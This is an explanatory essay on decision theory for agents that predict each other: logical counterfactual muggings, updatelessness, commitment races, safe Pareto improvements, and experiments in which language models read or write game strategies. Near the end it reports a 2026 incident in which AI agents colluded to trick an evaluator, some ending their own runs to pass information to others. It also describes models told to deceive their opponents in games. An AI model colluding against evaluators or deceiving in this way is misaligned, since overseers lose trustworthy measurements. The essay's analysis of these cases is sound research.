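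An ordinary Bayesian cooperates only if she expects defecting to reduce her later rewards. Against a grim trigger, that requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. An embedded Bayesian who thinks her opponent is probably a copy can cooperate even if she cares only about the current round, because she expects the opponent to defect if she does. The argument about inductors leaves out both reasons. A BRIA doesn't need either, because it only compares the rewards it received with the rewards its hypotheses promised.

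Experience may not reveal which assumption is correct. Two players who always cooperate never observe what would happen if one of them defected, and an experiment that the opponent can't foresee shows only how the opponent responds to a surprise.

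## Can knowing more about an opponent leave an agent worse off?

I. J. Good proved that an agent should expect to decide at least as well with free information as without it. But his theorem assumes that nobody else reacts to the agent having the information. If a predictor or opponent does react, learning a fact, even a mathematical one, can leave the agent worse off.

### A mugging that depends on a digit of π

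*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* adapts a thought experiment about a coin toss. In one version, a reliable predictor computes a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is even, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on an odd digit. The agent knows the rules.

Before the agent computes the digit, its credence in each case is 0.5. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If the agent then computes the digit and finds that it is odd, paying would cost $100 and bring nothing, so an agent that acts on everything it knows refuses.

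The predictor foresees this. Over 1,000 different digits, half of them odd, an agent that always pays makes $4.95 million, while one that computes each digit and then refuses to pay makes nothing. The second agent would have done better if it couldn't compute the digits.

An updateless agent avoids this loss because it picks the policy its earlier beliefs favoured, even after learning more. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying with the example of an agent that can't compute the digit but has to write a program that can. The program will face the predictor, and the agent must decide whether the program pays. This amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 on an even digit and loses $100 on an odd one. An agent that would accept the bet should write a program that pays, even though the digit may be as obvious to that program as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes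 on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that the program should pay the predictor but still compute the digit before taking an ordinary bet on it.

The predictor's task is less clear, because when the digit is even, it has to work out what the agent would do after calculating that the digit is odd, a result no correct calculation would give. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, the predictor replaces the result of the calculation in the agent's program with "odd" and runs the edited program. A reader objected that the answer then depends on how the predictor chooses to edit. The difficulty disappears if the agent learns the parity only from the predictor, because the predictor can then run the unedited program and give it a false report.

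*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes a version with two agents, one that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If the digit is odd, the paperclip agent controls a universe that could hold 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If it is even, the staple agent controls one that could hold 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. While neither knows the digit, both would agree that whoever gets control should hand it to the other, because each would trade a 50% chance of 10¹⁰ of what it wants for a 50% chance of 10²⁰. Once they learn that the digit is odd, the paperclip agent has nothing to gain by keeping the agreement.

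### Why a logical inductor cannot go back to its prior

Garrabrant's second obstacle for agents that use logical inductors is a problem of this kind. An agent again chooses between $5 and $10. It faces a predictor that is far more powerful, except that the agent learns a certain random bit much earlier. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large bonus if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. With a bonus of $100, the policies compare as follows:

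| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

Garrabrant's agent ends up almost always taking the $10. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus, so the $10 is worth more than the $5. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0, which it can no longer influence. Exploration doesn't help, even though this predictor can foresee it, because taking the $5 when the bit is 0 never earns a bonus that day.

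Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. For example, someone with no secret may refuse to answer questions, even though refusing hurts her socially, so that refusing won't reveal that she has a secret when she does have one.

A Bayesian can solve the problem by using its prior, which covers both values of the bit, to choose the best rule for turning observations into actions. A logical inductor has no prior of this kind. Its prices on the first day may be absurd, and its conditional prices don't determine its prices after it learns more, so they are a poor guide to how it should respond to later calculations.

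The agent could instead choose its policy using the prices from some later day, but it is unclear which day. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski raises the case of a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, and asks how many heuristics about primes the agent should use. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 because a number near 10¹⁰⁰ is not prime, and would have paid $10,000 if it were:

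| What the agent takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Its size | 0.43% | −$56 |
| Also that it is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| Also that it is not a multiple of 3 | 1.30% | $32 |
| A complete test | 0% | −$100 |

Whether the agent should pay depends on when it stops thinking. It should refuse at the first two stopping points, pay at the third and refuse at the fourth. Demski sees no clear line between thinking too much and thinking too little.

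### Logical time

An agent that fixes its policy before thinking about its opponent has in a sense moved first, regardless of when it acts. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) calls this ordering logical time. Its example is a chess player who considers moving her bishop, plays out the game in her head, loses, and moves something else. The real game depends on the imagined one, so it comes later in logical time. Demski offers the idea as an aid to intuition and doesn't want it formalised separately from a theory of logical cause and effect.

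An agent that predicts its opponent is trying to be later than it in logical time, and two agents that predict each other compete to be later. An agent may predict its opponent by looking at similar games that are small enough to work through, including the same game between versions of the players that have had less time to think. These games act as earlier rounds, so an agent can play tit for tat in a single Prisoner's Dilemma by copying what the version of its opponent with less time to think did.

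FairBot already behaves rather like this. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski points out that one can calculate FairBot's moves in rounds, reading □x as "x has been true in every round so far". Calculated this way, FairBot plays the grim trigger. Against DefectBot, it cooperates in the first round and defects in every later one, and defection is the move FairBot actually makes against DefectBot.

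But repeated games have many equilibria, and so do imagined ones. Two agents could imagine a history of mutual defection and continue it. They may also imagine different histories. A reader of Demski's article asked when agents would have an incentive to use compatible notions of logical time.

### Committing before looking

In the game of Chicken, it pays to be earlier. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, analyse a version with a costly crash. These are one driver's payoffs, taking 0.5 as the cost to each if both swerve:

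| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −0.5 | −1 |
| Go straight | 0 | −10 |

Suppose Alice's opponent predicts her perfectly and makes the best reply. If her policy is to go straight whatever she sees, the opponent swerves, so she gets 0 and the opponent gets −1. If her policy is to swerve when she sees the opponent going straight, the opponent goes straight and the payoffs are reversed. In the first case, the opponent loses because it can predict her. If Alice had known that it couldn't, she would have had no reason to expect her commitment to make it swerve.

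In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how, when both sides see this advantage, each wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. Let q be a driver's credence that her opponent has already committed to going straight, and suppose that uncommitted drivers swerve. Her expected payoff is −10q if she commits and −0.5 − 0.5q if she waits, so she should commit if q is below 1/19, or about 5%. If q is that low for both drivers, both commit and get −10 each. More thought might have warned them, but each had a reason not to stop and think, because she might find that the other had committed first.

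In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems modify themselves to punish bullies. They use different formulas for a fair division, so each later regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war. A clever agent might avoid such a commitment, but Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes agents to commit before they have become clever. People rarely make threats that would hurt them to carry out, but he finds little reassurance in this because a program can bind itself just by changing its code. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

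Economists have studied a milder form. Dutta describes an explanation of strikes and wars in which both sides commit to aggressive demands and incur a penalty if they back down. In the game above, a driver facing a crash would back down if the penalty were less than 9, the difference between her payoffs from crashing and swerving, but an agent that has deleted its ability to swerve can't back down at all.

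### Commitments that can be reopened

Macé and colleagues propose that agents should be able to revise a commitment when they think of a possibility they had missed. Suppose Alice commits to going straight because she assumes every opponent will predict this and swerve. She then sees the other car coming straight at her and realizes that some drivers go straight no matter what. A closed-minded agent would keep its commitment and crash into such a driver.

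An open-minded agent asks which policy it should have chosen at the start if it had thought of reckless drivers then. Let p be the prior probability it should have given them. Always going straight has an expected payoff of −10p, since only reckless drivers crash into an agent that does so. Swerving when the other car goes straight has an expected payoff of −1. Alice should therefore swerve if p is above 1/10. At p = 0.2, swerving improves her expected payoff from −2 to −1.

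An ordinary predictor can exploit this. It predicts that seeing an oncoming car will make Alice think of reckless drivers, so it goes straight and she swerves. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both unexploitable and optimal under the agent's revised prior. They prefer the second property.

Two open-minded drivers who commit at the same moment might both reconsider and swerve, getting −0.5 each instead of −10. But a driver who knows that her opponent is open-minded does better by being closed-minded, so the race could start again, this time over who becomes closed-minded first. Macé and colleagues leave unresolved when an agent would want to become closed-minded.

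*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that agents resist such pressure by not simulating each other until they have committed. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw, and now argues only that the method might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating. Chicken is different because two commitments to go straight conflict completely.

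### Making the crash cheaper

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer instead considered people who each have an agent play for them. As Levine explains, they asked whether these people could change their agents' actions and incentives so that none of the people does worse, without having to predict how the agents will play. They called such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

In Chicken, the owners might replace the crash with a minor collision in which each of them loses 2, while having their agents treat it as a loss of 10. The agents' incentives stay the same, so they should play as before. If they used to crash in one game in 20, each owner's average loss from crashes falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per game, and every other outcome is unchanged. The owners can do this without knowing how often their agents crash or which one usually swerves.

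The agents have to keep treating the collision as a disaster. If they acted on how bad it really is, committing before looking would be worthwhile whenever q was below 1/3, rather than only when it was below 1/19, and they would collide more often. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) discusses a special case, in which someone threatens something the agent's owner doesn't mind losing, and the agent responds exactly as it would to a real threat. This works only if the other side believes the agent will respond this way. Unlike a commitment never to give in, it doesn't harm the other side.

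Programs that can read each other could instead renegotiate, as *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes. Each program works out its usual move, and if both would go straight and both contain a renegotiation clause, they swerve and get −0.5 each instead of −10. For any given pair of usual moves, the clause can't leave either player worse off. But a driver might leave it out to keep the threat of a real crash, and if both drivers did so, they would face the original race again. Safe Pareto improvements can make a failed race much less harmful, but they don't remove the advantage of committing first.

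### Should an agent ignore what it has worked out?

An updateless agent has an advantage over an opponent that updates, because its policy is settled and the opponent has to adapt to it. Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that two updateless agents have no such advantage over each other. Each wants to understand how the other's policy depends on its own, but also wants to decide first, which he calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing a single move, and the agents have less time to do it. To reach a good equilibrium, they also need to learn about each other, even if only from imagined rounds. Two agents that set aside what they have learned have no reason to end up with the same prior.

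Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a predictor that returns every week with the same mugging and the same digit. An agent that is updateless about the digit pays $100 every week for ever, for the sake of a world in which arithmetic is different. A broad prior contains many stranger worlds, some of which reward foolish behaviour in this one, and a fully updateless agent may keep acting for their sake however much it learns.

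He suggests, as a compromise, that the agent act on beliefs that lag behind its current ones but keep advancing. If in week t it uses the beliefs it held in week t/2, and it computes the digit in week 10, it pays for 19 weeks, losing $1,900, and then stops. If the predictor instead used a new digit each week, which the agent computed only on hearing the offer, the agent's older beliefs would never include the answer, so it would keep paying and average $4,950 a week.

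The agent's earlier self would still prefer it never to update, and might try to commit it in advance to not updating. Demski answers that this preference is only as good as the earlier beliefs it rests on, and an agent that began with a broad, ignorant prior has little reason to trust those beliefs. He still favours being updateless about empirical facts. He doubts that being updateless about logical facts makes sense, though he is uncomfortable with treating the two so differently.

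## Do AI systems reason about one another in these ways?

An agent can predict an opponent's move by proving what it will be, by simulating the opponent, or by assigning probabilities to the possible moves. It can also compare the opponent's text with text it already knows, as CliqueBot does, without working out what the text implies. All four methods can lead to the same move, so we can't tell which method two programs used just from seeing them cooperate.

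### The tournaments of 2013 and 2014

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the forum LessWrong in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once, with ten seconds to examine its opponent's code and choose a move. The top three, which scored 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored the code and chose at random, though the winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

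Programs that tried to use their opponents' code often made mistakes. One crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code. One entrant submitted a program despite noticing that it cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself. Few programs could recognise a random opponent and punish it, so entrants lost little by playing at random.

Luck also helped. When a reader repeated the tournament 100 times, the original winner had the third-highest average score, and the other two random programs came sixth and seventh. The second-place program effectively always defected.

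In a 2014 tournament, eleven programs played 100-round matches under rules that let them simulate each other. The same three programs tied for first in 963 of 1,000 runs. All three simulated future rounds and generally cooperated if they found that the opponent would punish defection. This is clear evidence of simulation, but the programs could also learn from their opponents' past moves. The designer of one joint winner thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well.

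### Can language models predict what a program will do?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to say whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To stop them relying on names such as "TitForTat", the researchers also hid the names of the strategies, and then scrambled every name in the code. These are some of the accuracies:

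| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, so they weren't relying only on the names. Mistral Small did far better when it reasoned step by step, which suggests it was tracing the code, a rough form of simulation. But the strategies come from a public library, and a model might recognise a well-known one by its structure. New programs, or existing ones with one line changed to alter their behaviour, would be a better test.

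The question also doesn't cover whether an opponent punishes defection, which a player needs to know. CooperateBot and tit for tat both count as cooperative here, but only tit for tat responds to defection by defecting.

### Language models that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. Each experiment had ten runs of ten stages. At each stage, each copy wrote a program, and the two programs received each other's code and played ten rounds. From the second stage on, each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own.

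One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for taking a coin of her own colour and loses 2 when her opponent takes one of that colour.

The programs used their opponents' code most at the first stage, and much less after that. The models themselves still reacted to each other between stages. Another model, GPT-4o, judged that only 9.9% of later programs were unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat.

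The cooperation is hard to interpret because a tit-for-tat program, which responds to moves, can sustain cooperation over ten rounds even if nobody reads any code. Running the same experiment with the code hidden would show how much the code contributed. A single-round game would be a harder test, because a program would have no earlier moves to respond to.

Models told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and wrote programs meant to mislead, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. One of their programs, in the Coin Game, simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move, but it did this by modeling an imagined opponent that always takes the largest immediate reward rather than by running the opponent's actual code.

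In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues had o4-mini repeatedly rewrite one player's program in response to its partner's code. They used three games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In one of them, the players get 11 each for the best pair of moves, but lose 30 each if only one of them plays its move from the second-best pair instead. The programs quickly reached the best outcome in all three games. In a harder task, where two players had to meet on a grid to collect food, performance was unstable and fell in the later steps.

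In this experiment too, the model read its partner's code while writing its own program, but the finished program did not read that code during play. The model also saw the results of trial games and any error messages, so it could have improved by trial and error. Because the players shared payoffs, neither had a reason to deceive or exploit the other. The results show that a model can adapt a program to a partner, but they don't show that it can tell when to trust an opponent.

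### Strategies written in plain language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced code with short documents in English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally or keeps them all. The dictator's document can make this choice depend on the recipient's document. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the dictator's strategy implied.

Glass wrote nine strategies and ran all 81 pairings, including each strategy against itself. Payoffs grew with the logarithm of the amount received, so taking everything was worth 4.11 to the dictator and sharing was worth 3.43 to each player. Mirror, which shares if the recipient would share with it, had the highest total. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last.

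The model seems to have inferred what the documents implied. A strategy called Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares, so the model had to predict a second encounter to apply it. All nine of its decisions for Chivalry match its separate decisions about how those recipients treat the constant sharer. This looks like informal simulation, though of very short and simple strategies.

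Simulation can't settle what two Mirrors will do. Each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate. Mirror's document doesn't mention proofs, yet the model's verdict was that both would share. Glass attributes this to the judge's disposition rather than to the strategy. A less trusting judge could have concluded from the same document that both would take.

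Two other models were given the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decisions in 79 of the 81 pairings, and Claude Fable 5 agreed in 78. They disagreed only about borderline descriptions, such as whether a strategy counted as one that subsidises exploiters. This shows that the documents were clear to several models, but each model was a judge with nothing at stake. None chose a strategy or faced an opponent trying to mislead it.

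### What models do when they can't see the opponent's strategy

Glass cites the benchmark *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) as having found that stronger reasoners defect more readily in single-round games. *CoopEval* reports this as a finding of earlier studies. In its own experiments, all six models consistently defected in single-round games, whether or not they used extended reasoning. The games included a Prisoner's Dilemma and three others in which self-interest works against the common good.

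Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't show that a model is bad at predicting others, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the model expects. In the benchmark's Trust Game, the first player's best move depends on what the second player does. If the second player cooperates, the first gets 10 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. The second player always gains by defecting, so a first player who predicts this will defect too, but so would a model that defects out of habit. Glass suggests that the same models might cooperate conditionally if they could read their opponent's policy, but his tournament doesn't test this.

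Tewolde and colleagues tested four changes to the rules: repeating the game with the same opponent, showing players each other's past behaviour, allowing contracts with payments, and offering a mediator that moves for any player who delegates to it. Contracts and mediators worked best. A mediator's plan is public, so it gives players some of what they would get from seeing each other's code. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing someone who delegates gets 3 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting. She never does worse by delegating than by defecting, so she doesn't need to predict her opponent.

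AI agents have also shown signs of cooperating outside designed games. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of a 2026 incident in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others. The agents might have done this because they were trained similarly, because they shared a goal, or because each believed the others would reason as it did, but we can't tell from the behaviour alone which explanation is right.

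### Populations of programs

In the simulated populations of Duclaux and colleagues, where programs that score higher become more common, cooperation took over once transparency reached a threshold. These results come from eight programs. Two make the same move in every match, and two are bounded FairBot and its mirror image. The other four simulate how the opponent plays against other programs, mainly the two constant ones. No language model took part, and the match outcomes came from theorems and, in two pairings, from an assumption about proof length.

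With full information, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Bounded FairBot sometimes took over the population, but more often it survived alongside CooperateBot and a program that cooperates with anyone who cooperates with CooperateBot. Adding two programs to the original eight reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. Keeping the original eight but reversing the assumption about proof length reduced it to 95.9%.

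With partial information, populations in three narrow ranges of low transparency cycled without settling. Under the opposite assumption about proof length, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

The payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 also favored cooperation somewhat, since a player gained only 1 by exploiting a cooperator and lost 2 if both players defected instead of cooperating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player would gain 2 and lose 2. Duclaux and colleagues expect advanced language models to cooperate more as transparency rises, but their simulations don't test that.

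Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran a similar calculation using the average scores of their three types of Kimi K2 agent. All the agents could see each other's code, but this did not guarantee that the cooperative type would prevail. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive type. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both.

Glass's nine strategies could also settle in two ways. From about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixtures, the population ended up almost entirely Mirror and two other conditional strategies, and the constant sharer nearly vanished. From the other mixtures, the constant sharer survived because Chivalry punished strategies that exploited it. In all three studies, a strategy's spread shows that it earns well against the others on the list, which it can do without reasoning about anyone.

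### Telling the methods apart

Researchers could distinguish the methods by changing an opponent in ways that affect each one differently:

| Test | Proof | Simulation | Matching the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the program without changing its behaviour | Same prediction, if the proof is still short enough | Same prediction | Prediction may change |
| Change one line so that the program defects | Prediction changes | Prediction changes | Prediction may stay the same |
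| Add a very long calculation that cannot affect the move | Still works | Runs out of time | May still work |
| Pair two programs that each cooperate unless they prove that the other defects | Predicts defection, for large enough search limits | Runs out of time | May predict cooperation |

The last test, which pairs two copies of bounded FairBot's mirror image, is especially useful because the right answer is surprising. A model could have memorised that answer, so the test should use new programs whose outcomes depend on the same kind of argument. A correct answer alone wouldn't show that the model can prove it, so the model should also give a machine-checkable proof.

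Graded belief needs a different test, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how confident a model is. Suppose one of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's strategies defects at random in 10% of rounds. It has a 35% chance of cooperating ten times in a row, so a model that understands it perfectly should give that outcome a credence of 0.35 and answer "no". If the strategy then cooperates throughout its test run, the benchmark marks that answer wrong. The models did worse on strategies that use randomness, but the scores don't show whether they were less confident in those answers.

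None of these experiments asked models for credences in mathematical statements they had not proved. A test could use digits of π that are known but too far out for the model to compute. A well-calibrated model should give a credence of about 0.1 to the claim that any such digit is a 7. But a model might have learned that answer from a textbook. A stronger test would use the outputs of newly written programs, with patterns that the model has to discover from examples. The model's credences should match the frequencies it can find, and move to 0 or 1 when it has time to finish the calculation.
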